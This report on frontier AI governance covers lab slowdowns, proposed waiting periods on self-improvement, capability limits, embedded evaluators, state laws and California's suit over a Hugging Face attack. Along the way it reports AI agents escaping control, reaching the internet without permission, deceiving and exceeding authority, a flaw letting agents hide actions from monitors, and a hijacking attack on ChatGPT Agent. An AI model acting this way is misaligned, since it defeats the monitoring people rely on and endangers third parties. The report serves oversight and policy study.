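| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Did not include GPT-6.1 Astra | A model reached the internet without permission |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | May train the base model further | Deception and exceeding its authority |
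| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research continues | Security of weights, and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Ends when misuse detection improves | Misuse |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors, for 14 days | Safety and security research | Time for people to study the model |

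Six weeks is a modest delay compared with how fast Anthropic has been moving. METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic has lost less than that, because it has stopped only the pretraining of its next model. The delay matters more for the work the company can finish in that time, such as moving the weights to secure clusters.

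Competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, when it launched Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models in the months after they called for a slower pace, and both argued that they had promised to moderate their work rather than stop it. Anthropic's delay shows that a company will accept some disadvantage without a guarantee from its rivals, but there is little sign so far that rivals have followed.

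### What a waiting period would limit

Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. AI already helps developers build its successors, and if it did all the work, each model could produce the next one faster than people could study it. A compulsory wait limits how often one model can produce the next.

The ceiling matters most when the work is fast. Suppose a developer needs each new model to build the next one. The table shows how many generations the developer could complete in a year, depending on how long the building itself takes.

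| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

With a 90-day wait, a developer could complete at most about four model generations a year, however good its models became at research, compared with up to 26 with a 14-day wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would therefore do little to restrain very fast self-improvement, although it gives the company a chance to learn what such a rule disrupts.

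A wait limits the number of steps but not their size, so a developer could still make one very large advance. It could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait, which makes the real slowdown smaller than the table suggests. It might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as advancing the frontier. To prevent this, a regulator would have to measure progress from the last model that completed a full wait rather than the last version released.

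### Amodei's five legislative principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes that Congress legally require companies with models at or near the frontier to follow some of these practices. He calls the proposal an early outline. Mynavi News and two Turkish reports, *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke ve 60-90 gün* and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), give the details.

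| Principle | What the law would require or allow | What the outline, as reported, leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model before release, and also when they begin training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents. | Which models are "new", and which incidents are serious |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators can block release, training or internal use. | How much risk is unacceptable |
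| Embedded evaluators | Independent reviewers get access close to that of an employee. | Who chooses them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and there are narrow exceptions for safety and alignment work. | How much more capable a model must be, and which research counts |
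| Pacing the frontier | Regulators can block a model that reaches a set capability without matching safety and security. | The capability levels, and the safety required at each |

The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Amodei wants everyone to share the burden of a longer wait. Based on the payoff table, we would expect this from a company that values restraint but fears being the only one to show it. He compares AI with aviation and medicine, where one careless company can endanger the public even if the rest behave well.

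The hardest line to draw is between ordinary AI assistance with research and full recursive self-improvement. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on chips, and Amodei doesn't want to ban those uses. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. He thinks today's models can't do this but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them. Most research will fall between these extremes. For example, if a model designs, runs and interprets every experiment but a person approves each one, somebody has to decide whether the approval is real supervision or a formality.

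Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, a law that only slows development would postpone the danger without removing it. Supporters of a ban make a similar complaint, and Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

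Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei wants export restrictions on chips and semiconductor technology to accompany the domestic rules. A law may have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that President Trump could veto it.

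### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers could relax the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

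The thresholds would be based on log-perplexity and other evaluations, as in Pachocki's essay eight days earlier. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably. OpenAI chose this requirement because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly developers can move from one model to the next, while OpenAI's proposal limits how capable their models can become before safeguards catch up. A waiting period is easier to apply because it mostly requires tracking time. However, it lets a developer proceed when the time is up even if nobody understands the model, unless the regulator extends the wait. A capability limit avoids this problem, but only if developers can agree on how to measure capability. Amodei's fifth principle is also a capability limit and has the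 same difficulty.

OpenAI has left most of its proposal undefined. It gives no number for the first threshold, and a log-perplexity score doesn't measure how much more intelligent a model is than a person. The post also doesn't specify how reliable monitoring would have to be, who would judge whether a developer had met the standard, or what would happen if one company refused to take part. Altman admits that the proposal is a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

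OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would be a good test of how strict the limits are meant to be. It is generally harder to monitor from its written reasoning than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it anyway. A monitoring standard that Astra could pass may not restrict the next model much. If Astra would fail, OpenAI would have to improve its monitoring before training anything beyond the first threshold, and it hasn't said whether it would do so if Google kept scaling.

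## Who checks that developers follow these practices?

A waiting period or a capability limit restrains a developer only if someone outside the company can tell whether it complied. Until recently, outsiders had to rely mainly on what developers chose to publish. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each let a few reviewers see much more, but on very different terms. This access is voluntary, so either company can narrow or end it. Legal duties are harder to escape, but most require developers to publish and report rather than give outsiders access.

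### Four levels of scrutiny

A published report lets anyone check whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion, but it doesn't show what the company left out. Six days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI added further limitations and an explanation of which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Readers of the first version couldn't have known that these were missing.

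Outside testers can run their own experiments, but only on the model they receive. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Testers also need more help from the developer than they used to. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI's May 2026 guide, explains that many early evaluations put questions to a model as a user would, whereas testing an agent properly requires tools and software around it.

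Outside testers with limited access can still find serious problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent into an attack that worked about half the time.

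An audit of records compares a company's claims with its internal documents. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months, so they can also ask staff about things nobody wrote down. Amodei wants these evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

| Level | What a checker can establish | What the developer can still withhold |
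|---|---|---|
| Published report | Whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion | Unfavourable results, raw data, unreleased models |
| Tests through limited access | How the supplied model behaves in the checker's own tests | Training data, internal use, other versions of the model |
| Audit of records | Whether internal documents support the company's claims | Documents outside the agreed scope |
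| Embedded evaluators | How staff apply the rules, and problems that no report mentions | Whatever the access agreement excludes, and evidence it redacts from the public version |

### What reviews of Anthropic's reports found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and the reviews have become more critical in places. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic shared evidence such as test results, observed behaviour and information about its safeguards. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report and judged whether the redactions were reasonable. Ordinary readers can't judge this because they can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or a weak argument.

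In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risks from automated AI research were low, partly on the basis of a survey about how people used its model. In May, METR (2026) argued that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

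The August report received two reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR had far more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

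That finding matters more than a general verdict of "low risk" because crossing a threshold has consequences under Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. She thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. If she is right, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model under its own policy, and its remaining commitments to delay could apply, depending on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic has said it will publish its own view of where it stands.

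### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October, a month after Amodei's commitment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

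UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly that Anthropic removed something and whether METR considers the removal justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The article also describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

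Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with its own standards. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough that one client may not matter much to its survival, but Anthropic may matter more to the people who run the joint business.

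An investigation that METR published on 5 November gives some idea of what deep access can reveal. It began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. From this work, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves the same caution METR applied to Anthropic's survey in May.

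The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risks METR is worried about. This concern is reasonable, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would raise it too.

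### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI had tried a form of inside access before its September promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers couldn't disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything, though they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

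The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had even less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end. That comes to at most 18 working days to study an attack by about 700 agents. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the output often missed key details or was simply wrong. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

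In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the terms below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' own statements, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main limits |
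|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI decides which staff it can freely talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One run; a second, broader assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
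| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful assignments for capable organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's terms also prevent OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to give one.

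But they fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

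What the assessments cover may matter more than the missing Slack access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. A narrow scope also limits what readers can conclude from a clean result. If a company breaks its rules in one of every 20 training runs, an auditor who examines one random run has a 5% chance of finding a violation. The chance rises to about 51% with 14 runs and 90% with 45. The largest run is a sensible place to start because a failure there could do the most damage, but an auditor can't learn from it how OpenAI handles the other runs.

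### Can an auditor be independent of the company that lets it in?

METR has largely avoided financial dependence, the most obvious kind. Donations fund it, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it free access to models. Its criticism of Anthropic in May and its disagreement over the threshold in November are also evidence that evaluators don't simply tell their hosts what they want to hear.

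Evaluators' dependence on access is harder to remove. An evaluator that criticises a company too sharply may not be invited back, and it can't do its work without access. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them far more. OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about talking to assessors.

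CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators who move between competing labs could carry secrets from one to another. Having evaluators use company laptops and office space partly addresses this without restricting what they can conclude. A company veto over publication goes much further than protecting secrets requires, so it's a good sign that METR's current agreement with Anthropic doesn't include one.

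Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell says six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Another weakness of the comparison is that the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

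Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed method of testing it, and companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Otherwise the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement instead of the company's.

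Her argument applies strongly to questions like whether a model would try to escape human control. It applies much less to whether a company ran the tests it promised before staff began using a model, or waited the 14 days it said it would. An auditor can answer these latter questions from dates and records, without new science. Oddly, OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on the harder kind of question.

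### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers risk such a fine if they refuse the Commission access, whereas refusing METR risks only bad publicity.

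California's SB 53 mainly makes companies' promises legally binding. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to follow the safety frameworks they publish and avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they don't have to use any. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

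SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer count without injury. So developers might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody.

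New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires regular audits, which will be annual from 2028. Until then, a developer can comply with American state law without any outsider examining its records.

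### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its four assessors. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he based his claims on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. In the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

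Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges, as part of the case, that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive. If a court agrees, a developer could face legal consequences for a voluntary promise even where no AI law required it to make one. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

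The state's evidence also shows how much regulators rely on what companies tell them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that expects to be sued over what it discloses may look less hard for such cases, which is an argument for requiring all companies to disclose them.

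The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter more. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

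### The White House Accord and the planned standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what is made public.

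OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. That is plausible, but the same agreements don't meet Altman's earlier pledge, which shows how little the Accord requires. A company can now point to the Accord when critics bring up a stricter pledge.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body. This could be useful because both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that embedded evaluation has no settled rules. Standard terms on access, funding and redactions would save each evaluator from negotiating its own, and would make it obvious when a company offered less than its competitors. But the founding companies would have an interest in rules they already meet. The body's standards will be more credible if evaluators and governments have a say in them, and if it publishes which members fail to meet them.

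### What independent gradings measure

Several outside groups have tried to score developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for keeping much more powerful AI under control.

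The panel works from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached that level. A grader can give the first answer more credit than the second, but can't tell from these answers how good the testing or the plan is.

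Academic studies also rely on what companies disclose. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero. Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have reached only 52%.

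OpenAI's record since then supports the objection that gradings give more credit for documents than for conduct. OpenAI did best on its White House commitments, but by its own count it lost control of agents dozens of times the following year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the commitments dated from 2023 and weren't written with swarms of agents in mind. Still, anyone who used its 83% score to judge how safely OpenAI ran its tests would have been badly misled.

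A low score is more informative than a high one, which shows only that the company has written down good rules. If a framework sets no conditions for pausing, staff have no rule to follow and auditors have nothing to check, however careful the company is in private. Graders could make high scores more informative by giving full marks only for practices that an outsider has confirmed, and by recording what happened to earlier promises. On that basis, Anthropic would get most of the credit for its September commitment to embedded evaluators, but would lose some because of Accenture's business ties. OpenAI would get partial credit until its assessors can speak to staff freely and check whether the company follows its own rules.
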